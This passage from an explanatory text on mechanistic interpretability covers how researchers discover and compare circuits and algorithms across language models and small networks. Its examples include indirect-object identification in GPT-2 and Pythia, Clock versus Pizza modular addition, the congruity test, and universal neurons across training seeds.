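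2. Score the components or the connections between them. Activation patching, the swap from the previous section, scores a component by how much the logit difference falls when its activation comes from the contrast input. This takes a separate run for every component, so researchers often use attribution methods, which estimate all the effects together. One of these, EAP-IG, multiplies the change in each activation between the two inputs by the gradient of the performance measure, averaged over several points between the inputs.
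3. Keep the smallest set that still does the task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.
4. Label each component's role. Path patching helps here by showing which heads feed which. It changes one head's output, lets only a chosen later head respond, and measures the effect on the answer. Researchers begin with the heads that affect the output directly and work backwards. They also test what each head does. For example, a mover head copies the name it attends to, so Tigges and colleagues simulated a head attending only to a given name and counted how often that name was among the five highest-scoring outputs.
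5. Match the roles across the two models, along with the connections between them.

The last step uses roles because head 5 of layer 3 in one model has no fixed counterpart in another. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and layer numbers don't correspond if the models differ in depth. A head can also change roles during training. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found that head 6 of layer 4 became a mover head after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and the model's performance stayed stable.

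### Faithfulness and overlap

A circuit is faithful if the model still does the task when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the contrast input. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define the score as

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

where m is the logit difference for the circuit, for the full model, and for an "empty" circuit in which every component takes its contrast activation. If the full model scores 3, the empty circuit −3 and the circuit 1.8, faithfulness is 4.8 / 6 = 0.8. It can exceed 1 if the components left out were working against the right answer.

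Researchers compare two circuits by computing the Jaccard similarity, described in an earlier section, between their sets of components. Two circuits of ten components that share six have 14 distinct components in total, so their similarity is 6/14, or about 0.43. The similarity expected by chance rises with circuit size. In a model with 100 components, it is about 0.05 for two random sets of ten and about 0.33 for two random sets of fifty.

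This calculation only works if the two circuits' components correspond, as they do when both circuits are in the same model. For separately trained models, one can only compute the overlap of the role labels.

### The same task in GPT-2 and Pythia

In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect-object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit works by eliminating the repeated name. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. They include duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of a token, and induction heads, which attend to the token after that copy. Inhibition heads then steer the mover heads away from "John", so the mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

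In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the analysis on the larger GPT-2 medium. Tigges and colleagues then looked for the same roles in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

| Role | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Induction heads, plus duplicate-token heads in every model except Pythia-160M |
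| Steer mover heads away from it | Inhibition heads | Inhibition heads | Inhibition heads |
| Copy the other name | Mover heads | Mover heads | Mover heads |
| Lower a name's score directly | Lower the right name, which hurts performance | Lower the repeated name, which helps | Lower the repeated name, which helps |

The two GPT-2 models share the three main steps (detect, inhibit, copy) but differ in the last row. In GPT-2 medium, the head that lowers the logit of the repeated name has a larger direct effect on the logit difference than any other head, so the models don't match in every component that matters for the answer.

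Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the steps stayed the same during training. At each checkpoint, they re-identified the heads in each role and divided their effect on the next step by the effect of all the heads that could influence it. Once the circuit had formed, the ratio was above 70% for the final step and generally above 50% for the earlier ones. The ratio didn't change abruptly when individual heads changed roles.

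This is good evidence that the main steps persist, but a ratio of 50% leaves half the effect unexplained, and that half could differ between models. The Pythia models also share an architecture and training data. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

A role label is more convincing if it correctly predicts what will happen on a new task. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium a list of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. The circuits for this task and the name task contained 32 heads in total, 25 of which were in both. The model was only 49.6% accurate on colours, partly because the inhibition heads were active but not directed at the wrong answers. The researchers forced three inhibition heads and the head that lowers scores to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to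 the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. Someone comparing two models could make the same kind of change in both and check whether the later heads respond alike.

### Measuring discovery noise first

Attributing a difference between circuits to the models requires knowing how much circuits differ when the model and task stay the same. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this for six tasks in five language models. They scored components with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. They took the highest-scoring 10% of components for each of 1,000 inputs, and defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half the inputs.

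The circuits found with EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. If a researcher used a different method on each model, the circuits could look different even if the models worked in the same way.

High overlap between circuits can also be misleading. Removing one task's EAP-IG circuit hurt performance on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Such components may be needed for almost any task. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their task, but few of the same neurons appeared from one input to the next.

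| EAP-IG circuits | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one input's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Overlap with the relevance-patching circuit for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies, including Merullo and colleagues', did not establish whether shared components reflect a shared algorithm or are needed for every task. This objection is weaker for the name and colour tasks, because their circuits contained only attention heads. Merullo and colleagues also analysed a third task, choosing a year later than a given one, and only 3 of the 18 components in its circuit were in the name circuit. Merullo and colleagues' successful intervention is stronger evidence of a shared algorithm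 than the overlap is.

### One mechanism or several within a task

The circuit can also depend on which examples of a task the researcher uses. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied this with a copying task. The model sees five words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and must then produce the target. They used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture. They found a circuit three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, using new examples each time. Their method, ACDC, removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output.

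In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, and circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366. Circuits from repeated runs on the same band therefore differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. The repeated circuits still worked equally well. When the researchers tested a circuit on examples from another run of the same band, its accuracy was 99% to 102% of the original value.

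Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Keeping only the connections found in all five was too strict, recovering just 14% in the largest model. Adding connections found for only one band to this smaller set improved performance on the other bands almost as much as on that band.

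The tests could detect separate mechanisms when a model had them. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They then removed components to confirm that the two rules used different parts of the model. The same pipeline found that the two mechanisms differed in both structure and function.

Rai and colleagues came to a different conclusion about other tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small and two larger models, then tested it on other variants in the same model. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer to another variant if it was less faithful there than that variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

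| Result | Pairs of variants | Median overlap of the two circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Some failures were large. One task lists objects in boxes and asks what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

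Rai and colleagues infer that a single task can involve several mechanisms. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for this. A failure in one direction may only mean that one mechanism includes the other, as when a circuit for adding three numbers also adds two. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in their largest model, where rare-word circuits scored 92.1% on common words but common-word circuits scored 71.7% on rare ones. They attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Some of the smaller failures Rai and colleagues found may also come from noise in circuit discovery, because they estimated noise by resampling the test inputs and did not repeat the discovery.

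The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the structure of the copying task unchanged, while asking about the eighth object instead of the first may require a different way of finding it. Both studies show that overlap is a poor substitute for testing transfer. Pairs that transferred both ways overlapped no more than pairs that transferred one way, and the repeated circuits in the largest Pythia model performed equally well despite an overlap of only 0.385.

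High faithfulness doesn't rule out several mechanisms in one circuit either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task and found one circuit for the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the addition-only circuit scored −0.17 on boxes. Almost all the mixed circuit's connections came from the circuits for the separate tasks. Two models could therefore each have a faithful circuit for a broad task but combine different mechanisms in it.

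Because one model's circuit cannot run inside another model, researchers can instead compare which task variants have circuits that transfer to each other within each model. In Rai and colleagues' study, circuits transferred in both directions between every pair of sequence-copying variants in all three models. For indirect-object identification, transfer failed in both directions for at least one pair in each model.

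### Two code models that agree on concepts but not on layers

In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared two models trained to write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust. For each concept, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote many prompts that used it in different contexts and kept the neurons that were active in all of them. Other prompts contained the same keyword outside its normal role, for instance in a comment. The concept's score was the share of the kept neurons that the keyword alone did not activate.

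The two models ranked the concepts similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. But the scores peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. For six Python concepts, including "import" and "break", Qwen had many active neurons by layers 2 and 3, whereas DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12. A researcher who looked for a Qwen circuit's counterpart at the same depth in DeepSeek would probably miss it.

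The agreement is about which concepts have dedicated neurons, which is much weaker than agreement about what those neurons compute. Some of it may come from the programming languages themselves, because Wilam found lower scores for keywords that are ambiguous outside their normal role. The disagreement about layers could be affected by differences in the overall scale of the models' activations, because the study counted a neuron as active above the same absolute threshold in both. With only two models, the study cannot show whether architecture, training data or chance caused the difference.

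### Rules for claiming a match

- State which steps the models are supposed to share. "Both models detect the repeated name, inhibit it and copy the other" is a claim that path patching can test in each model. It leaves open how each step works inside, and the next section covers congruity, a score that researchers have applied to this task.
- Use the same discovery method, type of contrast input, faithfulness threshold and evaluation in both models. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the core's components instead of only the selected ones, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.
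- Repeat the discovery with fresh examples and a second method. Base the comparison on parts that recur in most runs.
- Find a circuit for an unrelated task in each model, and don't count components that appear in both tasks' circuits as evidence of a match unless further tests show a specific role.
- Fix the role tests and their thresholds before examining the second model. Report how much of each step the labelled heads explain, and which roles are present in only one model.
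- Change the corresponding parts in both models on new inputs, and check that the later parts and the output respond as predicted.
- Limit the claim to the input variants and the particular models tested. A later section covers whether circuits recur across seeds.

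## Deciding whether two networks run the same algorithm

Two circuits can have parts that play the same roles but work differently inside. To compare the computational steps inside them, researchers have used tasks small enough that they can write a network's whole computation as a formula. The best-known example is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must give the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 59, the answer for 40 and 30 is 11.

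### Two ways to add on a circle

Networks trained on this task often place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. A network normally has several such circles, each with its own k.

Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and others described a transformer that adds the two angles, as the hand of a clock does. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this procedure the Clock. It multiplies coordinates of the two points:

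cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The logit (raw score) for a candidate answer c is the dot product of this new point with the point for c:

Clock logit = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The Clock needs products of the two inputs, which attention can supply.

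Zhong and colleagues found a second procedure, the Pizza, that doesn't need them. It averages the two points instead:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos t, sin t), where t = w(a + b)/2

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line, or which slice of the pizza, the midpoint is on. It then has to double the angle t. For this it can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Subtracting the size of the midpoint's second coordinate from the size of its first gives about |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b)), and doing the same with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The dot product with the point for c is then

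Pizza logit ≈ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

ReLU units can compute absolute values, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). With only two terms, the approximation for cos 2t is crude, giving 0.54 instead of 0.71 at t = 22.5 degrees. One Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used 44 hidden units for a single circle, and the units' weighted sum followed the cosine closely.

The Pizza logit is the Clock logit times an extra factor that depends on a − b. When k = 1, a = 1 and b = 30, the two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre and the factor is |cos(29π/59)|, or about 0.03. Both formulas still give 31 the highest score, but the Clock's lead over the nearest wrong answers is 0.0057, while the Pizza's is 0.00015, so a little noise would make the Pizza fail. Adding a second circle can prevent this, because at k = 2 the factor for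 the same pair is 0.999.

### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo p = 59. Model A had fixed, equal attention, so its attention layer could only add the inputs together. Model B learned its attention in the usual way. Both reached 100% accuracy and placed the numbers on circles, so the embeddings alone can't distinguish the models. Two tests based on the formulas might distinguish them.

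Gradient symmetry compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two input embeddings. A Pizza logit depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so it responds identically to a change in either, whereas a Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The score is the cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over many choices of a, b and c.

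Distance irrelevance is the average standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs (a, b) with the same a − b, divided by that logit's standard deviation over all pairs. If the logit depends only on a − b, the score is 0.

| Test | Ideal Pizza | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 100% | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Model A is therefore the Pizza network, although one sentence in the paper reverses the labels.

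Zhong and colleagues also cut Model A's embeddings down to one circle at a time and compared all 205,379 logits with each formula. The Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance, and the Clock formula about 75%. Even a perfect Pizza would match the Clock formula at about 80%, because the formulas differ only by the extra factor, so the 75% is not evidence of a partial Clock. Someone who tested only the Clock formula could have mistaken Model A for a noisy Clock.

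With a single circle, Model A's accuracy also fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the extra factor predicts. Model B's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

The case that Model B is a Clock is weaker. By the Clock formula, gradient symmetry should average exactly 0 over all inputs and answers, but Model B scored 33.4%. An ideal Clock also gives every correct answer the same logit, so its distance irrelevance would be undefined (0 divided by 0). Model B's score of 0.85 therefore describes how its logits depart from the formula. Zhong and colleagues report the formula comparison only for Model A.

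Between these two extremes, strong attention usually led to a Clock and weak attention to a Pizza, and wider networks needed stronger attention to become Clocks. But the architecture didn't fully determine the algorithm. After several tries, training a network with full attention and a width of 1,024 produced a Pizza, with a gradient symmetry of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.16. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings. In the rest, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, which neither formula is meant to describe.

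### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas follow one abstract algorithm. They model this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, for example, the remainders after division by 7 and 13 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

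Since 59 is prime, it has no factors to use in this way, but circles allow an approximate version. On the circle with k = 3, numbers that differ by 20 are neighbours, because 3 × 20 is one more than 59. A hidden unit that responds when the sum is 31 will therefore also respond to 11 and 51. Model A's three main circles had k = 17, 3 and 44. Together with its nearest neighbours, 31 forms the group {24, 31, 38} on the first circle, {11, 31, 51} on the second and {27, 31, 35} on the third. Only 31 belongs to all three groups. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset, and the whole scheme the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

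The scheme predicts that the input to each first-layer unit is a sum of two waves, one in a and one in b, and that the number of different values of k grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found both patterns in networks of one to four layers, including the designs that produce Clocks and Pizzas. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use values of k that give exact remainders. But the prediction about k fails for networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which use every possible frequency.

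This is all compatible with the distinction between Clock and Pizza. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may implement the scheme in very different ways, and they compare this to two programmers implementing the same search procedure with different data structures.

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues raised a factual challenge in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, arguing that ordinary training doesn't produce Clocks. They looked at what the hidden units receive just after attention. They prove that if each unit receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), all the pairs (a, b) together form a disc when the shifts φ and ψ are equal in every unit, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) when the shifts are independent. The disc is the Pizza's set of midpoints, up to scale. A Clock would instead produce a circle, with all pairs that have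 the same sum at a single point.

They then examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance within the group of units studied, and the points formed a disc. They also trained hundreds of new networks and classified the shapes by counting holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. The first layer's shape was mostly a disc with either kind of attention, but it was a torus in a simpler design that receives the two embeddings side by side.

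This is strong evidence against a pure Clock in the first layer, especially as it includes the network that Zhong and colleagues had called one, but it doesn't rule out that attention makes a difference. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the two earlier tests, the two kinds of network overlapped, so neither test could classify every network correctly. Their gradient symmetry still differed a great deal on average, with a distance of 0.78 between the two distributions, compared with a maximum of 1.35 between any two of the four designs. Some first-layer units in the networks with learned attention also carried a term in a + b, which requires multiplication. A network that does a little multiplication in its attention layer and the rest in its hidden units would fit all these results, including Model B's 33.4%.

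| Question | Kind of disagreement | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Do both kinds of network combine several circles to single out the answer? | Factual | Yes, when the embeddings are circular |
| Does learned attention pass a pure Clock circle to the hidden units? | Factual | Apparently not in ordinary training |
| Do the two kinds of attention lead to the same computation up to that point? | Factual | Similar, but not identical on average |
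| Are multiplying, and averaging then taking absolute values, the same algorithm? | Level of description | No if the description includes how the angles combine; yes if it starts after that |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also say that all four designs, including the one with the torus, compute the same map from a torus to a circle. That description is probably too coarse to be useful. The map is modular addition itself in geometric form, so any network that puts its inputs on circles and answers correctly computes it. The approximate Chinese Remainder account is more informative, because a network can get every sum right without fitting it.

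### The same dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is one case of group multiplication, a task in which a network combines two elements of a mathematical group. For example, the elements might be the 120 ways of rearranging five items, and combining two of them means doing one after the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an algorithm that networks could use for any finite group. The network turns elements a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of each candidate answer c. The score for c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of the final matrix, which is highest when c is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the frequency, so the Clock is a special case. In a network trained on rearrangements of five items,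 two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They found that the input to almost every hidden unit took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset, such as all the rearrangements that move item 1 to position 5. They concluded that the network checks which cosets the answer belongs to.

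Two ReLU units can check whether the combined rearrangement moves item 1 to position 5. The first rearrangement moves item 1 to some position m, and the second moves the item in some position n to position 5, so the combined one moves item 1 to position 5 exactly when m = n. One unit gives the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracts the value of m from the value of n. A positive output means that m and n differ. An output of zero is ambiguous, because ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so a second unit computes the same difference with the signs reversed. The answers for all 25 combinations of item and position together identify the combined rearrangement.

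Much of the evidence fits both accounts. The answers to "is item i in position j?" form a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, whose entries are combinations of a constant and the larger of Chughtai and colleagues' two families. The other family records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and Stander and colleagues found units for that too. A network that checks cosets would therefore have logits that the matrix account explains well. The two accounts differ over whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices or cancels matched values, and the small number of distinct values in each unit favours cancellation, which is Stander and colleagues' account.

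McCracken and colleagues have since suggested that approximate cosets account for both modular addition and rearrangements. They ran experiments only on modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for the rest, so their suggestion is a conjecture for other groups. Wu, Jaburi and others (2024) have also worked towards a unified, verifiable account.

If the two teams had studied networks trained on different data, readers could easily have attributed the difference to the data. Comparing two networks by their published descriptions is therefore unreliable unless someone has tested both descriptions on both networks.

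### Comparing algorithms without naming them

To avoid this problem, Sun and Toneva propose a test called congruity, which checks whether two networks run the same algorithm without needing a description of it. An algorithm can be implemented in many ways. If two networks share an algorithm, implementations of the first network's algorithm should be no easier to tell apart from implementations of the second's than from each other.

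1. In each network, find components that don't affect the task.
2. Make variants of each network by replacing the activations of those components with activations from other inputs. The variants should all run the original algorithm.
3. Measure the distance between the representations of two variants by how badly a linear map predicts one from the other, in whichever direction is worse.
4. Draw two variants of network 1 and one of network 2, and note whether the two from network 1 are closer to each other. The share of draws in which they are is p₁. Swapping the networks gives p₂.
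5. Compute congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If nothing distinguishes the two sets of variants, p₁ and p₂ are both about 0.5 and congruity is 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and congruity is 0. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.7, congruity is 0.4.

The formula can give a congruity of 1 even when the two sets of variants are easy to tell apart. This can happen when the variants of network 1 are nearly identical and those of network 2 are spread widely around them, because p₁ is then 1 and p₂ can be 0. It is safer to report p₁ and p₂ separately.

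Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on their list-checking networks from the first section, 100 for each of six hand-built algorithms. The networks had two to six layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, which differ in how they check the sorted list, and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Congruity therefore distinguished sorting from counting, and also the sorting algorithms from one another.

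They then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, with ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The high scores within families are informative. The models differ greatly in size and step 2 leaves most of each network unchanged, so variants of one model might always have been closer to each other than to variants of another model.

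The low score between families is harder to interpret. Sun and Toneva take it to confirm that the families use different circuits, but the circuits in the previous section shared their three main steps. Models in one family also have the same tokenizer and similar training data, either of which could make their representations more alike whatever algorithm they use. The calibration doesn't rule this out, because its 100 networks per algorithm were built separately, whereas the language-model variants came from overwriting parts of one network. A useful control would be to compute congruity between the same models on tasks where they are known to work alike or differently.

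In another experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech, which gives some idea of what a middling score means. Congruity was 0.48 across all kinds of tokens. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected GPT-2 to predict mostly from grammar.

The test also requires choosing a level of description. Sun and Toneva say the level depends on which changes count as harmless in step 2. If a researcher allowed replacements that turn a Clock into a Pizza, the two would count as the same algorithm.

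### When several algorithms fit one network

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence can distinguish it from the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network in the first section showed how badly identifiability can fail. Sun and Toneva describe the general problem as a many-to-many relationship, in which one algorithm can fit many circuits and one circuit can fit many algorithms. The problem arises whether researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network or start with a circuit and interpret it, and flexible alignment maps make it worse.

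Besides seeing a difference where there is none, researchers can miss a real one if they fit the same algorithm to both networks and overlook another that fits only one.

Sometimes the question has no single right answer. Sun and Toneva point out that for any two networks with the same outputs, one can build a third that runs both computations side by side and averages the results. Either algorithm is a valid description of this third network. Ordinary training may also produce networks that combine two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues found a gradual boundary between Clock and Pizza networks, and suggest that some networks may use one procedure on some circles and the other on the rest.

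It helps to test every candidate algorithm on both networks and report all the scores, including the low ones. The Pizza formula's 99% on Model A is much more informative alongside the Clock formula's 75%. When several candidates do equally well, the claim should cover only what they have in common, such as combining several circles. Even then, the result covers only the algorithms that someone has thought to test, which didn't include the Pizza before 2023.

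## Counting neurons, attention heads and circuits that recur across seeds

Researchers can also compare networks without a candidate algorithm by counting how many parts of one network have a counterpart in another. Many of these counts use language models that differ only by seed. Changing the seed is about the smallest change to a training run, so the counts give a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect when the data or architecture also differs.

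### How to count matching neurons

In a language model, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit in an MLP block.

1. Run the same tokens through both networks and record every neuron's activation on each token.
2. Correlate each neuron in the first network with every neuron in the second.
3. For each neuron in the first network, keep the highest correlation (its best match).
4. Replace the neurons in each layer of the second network with random mixtures of them, which approximates a random rotation of the layer, and find the best match again. This is the baseline.
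5. Subtract the baseline from the best match to get the excess correlation. With several other networks, average the result over them.
6. Count the neurons whose excess is above a threshold.

The baseline is needed because the highest of many thousands of correlations will be well above zero by chance. The mixtures carry the same information as the neurons, so a high excess means a single neuron in the second network matches better than an arbitrary direction would.

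Suppose networks A and B have four neurons each, with the following correlations.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| A4 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

For simplicity, let the baseline be 0.20 throughout. With best matches, A's neurons have excess correlations of 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.40. One-to-one matching uses each neuron only once and picks the pairing with the highest total correlation. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B4, A3 with B3 and A4 with B2, which gives excess correlations of 0.70, −0.10, 0.35 and 0.40.

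| Threshold for excess correlation | A's neurons that count, best match | A's neurons that count, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 1 |

The methods disagree about A2, which responds much like A1. Best matching pairs both neurons with B1, but one-to-one matching pairs B1 only with A1. Best matching is better for testing whether a given neuron has a counterpart, and one-to-one matching is better for testing whether two layers contain the same set of neurons. Best-match counts also depend on which network's neurons are being matched. At a threshold of 0.50, two of A's neurons have a counterpart in B, but only one of B's has a counterpart in A.

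### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used the best-match method on five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through each copy and called a neuron universal if its average excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of one copy's 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was also about 1.3% for Pythia-160M, but 4.2% for GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but they did not have enough models to test this.

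They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. Averaging over four models could also hide a neuron's absence from one of them, but this seems to have been uncommon. For universal neurons, the best match in the most similar model was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one.

Unlike most neurons, the universal neurons also tended to have large weights and to be inactive on most tokens but strongly active on a few, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families.

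| Family | What it responds to | Where or how often it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet | One letter and, less strongly, tokens that start with it | Found for 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Mostly the fifth to seventh layers |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | Mostly the first three layers |
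| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout the network |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as places in Japan | Hard to label automatically, so probably undercounted |

Many universal neurons were near-duplicates of others in the same model. For example, 105 responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. The number of universal neurons is therefore not the number of distinct shared features.

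Other neurons are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Suppression neurons lower the probability of such a set, and partition neurons raise it for one part of the vocabulary while lowering it for the rest. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. Five Pythia models of different sizes showed much the same pattern. The distribution of roles across a network can therefore recur even if no neuron has an exact counterpart in another model.

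Entropy neurons make the model less certain without favouring any particular token. They use the normalization before the output, which roughly divides the residual stream by its length. Suppose the stream has a component of 3 that the output layer uses, and a neuron adds 4 in a direction that the output layer ignores. The length rises from 3 to 5, so the normalized value of that component falls from 1 to 0.6, and the token probabilities become more even.

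Attention-deactivation neurons make a head attend to the marker at the beginning of the text. Most heads add almost nothing to the residual stream when they attend there, so they are effectively off. Gurnee and colleagues tested the entropy and deactivation roles by intervening in individual models. The interventions are better evidence of what these neurons do in those models than of whether models trained from other seeds have them.

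### Persistence and ablation

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the count at three points in the training of five GPT-2 small models, using 5 million tokens. They compared one model with each of the others separately and averaged the percentages.

| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
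| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Raising the threshold by 0.1 cuts the count by half or more, a much larger effect than tripling the training time. The table gives little information about when universal neurons first emerge, because the earliest checkpoint is a quarter of the way through training. By then, the count at the 0.5 threshold had already reached 83% of its value at 300,000 steps.

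Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the early-middle layers.

Nandan and colleagues then set the universal neurons' outputs to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially. Zeroing all the non-universal neurons changed them very little. They conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned. But about 95% of neurons are non-universal, so the second result, taken literally, means the MLP blocks could lose nearly all their neurons with little effect. That would be surprising and needs a separate check.

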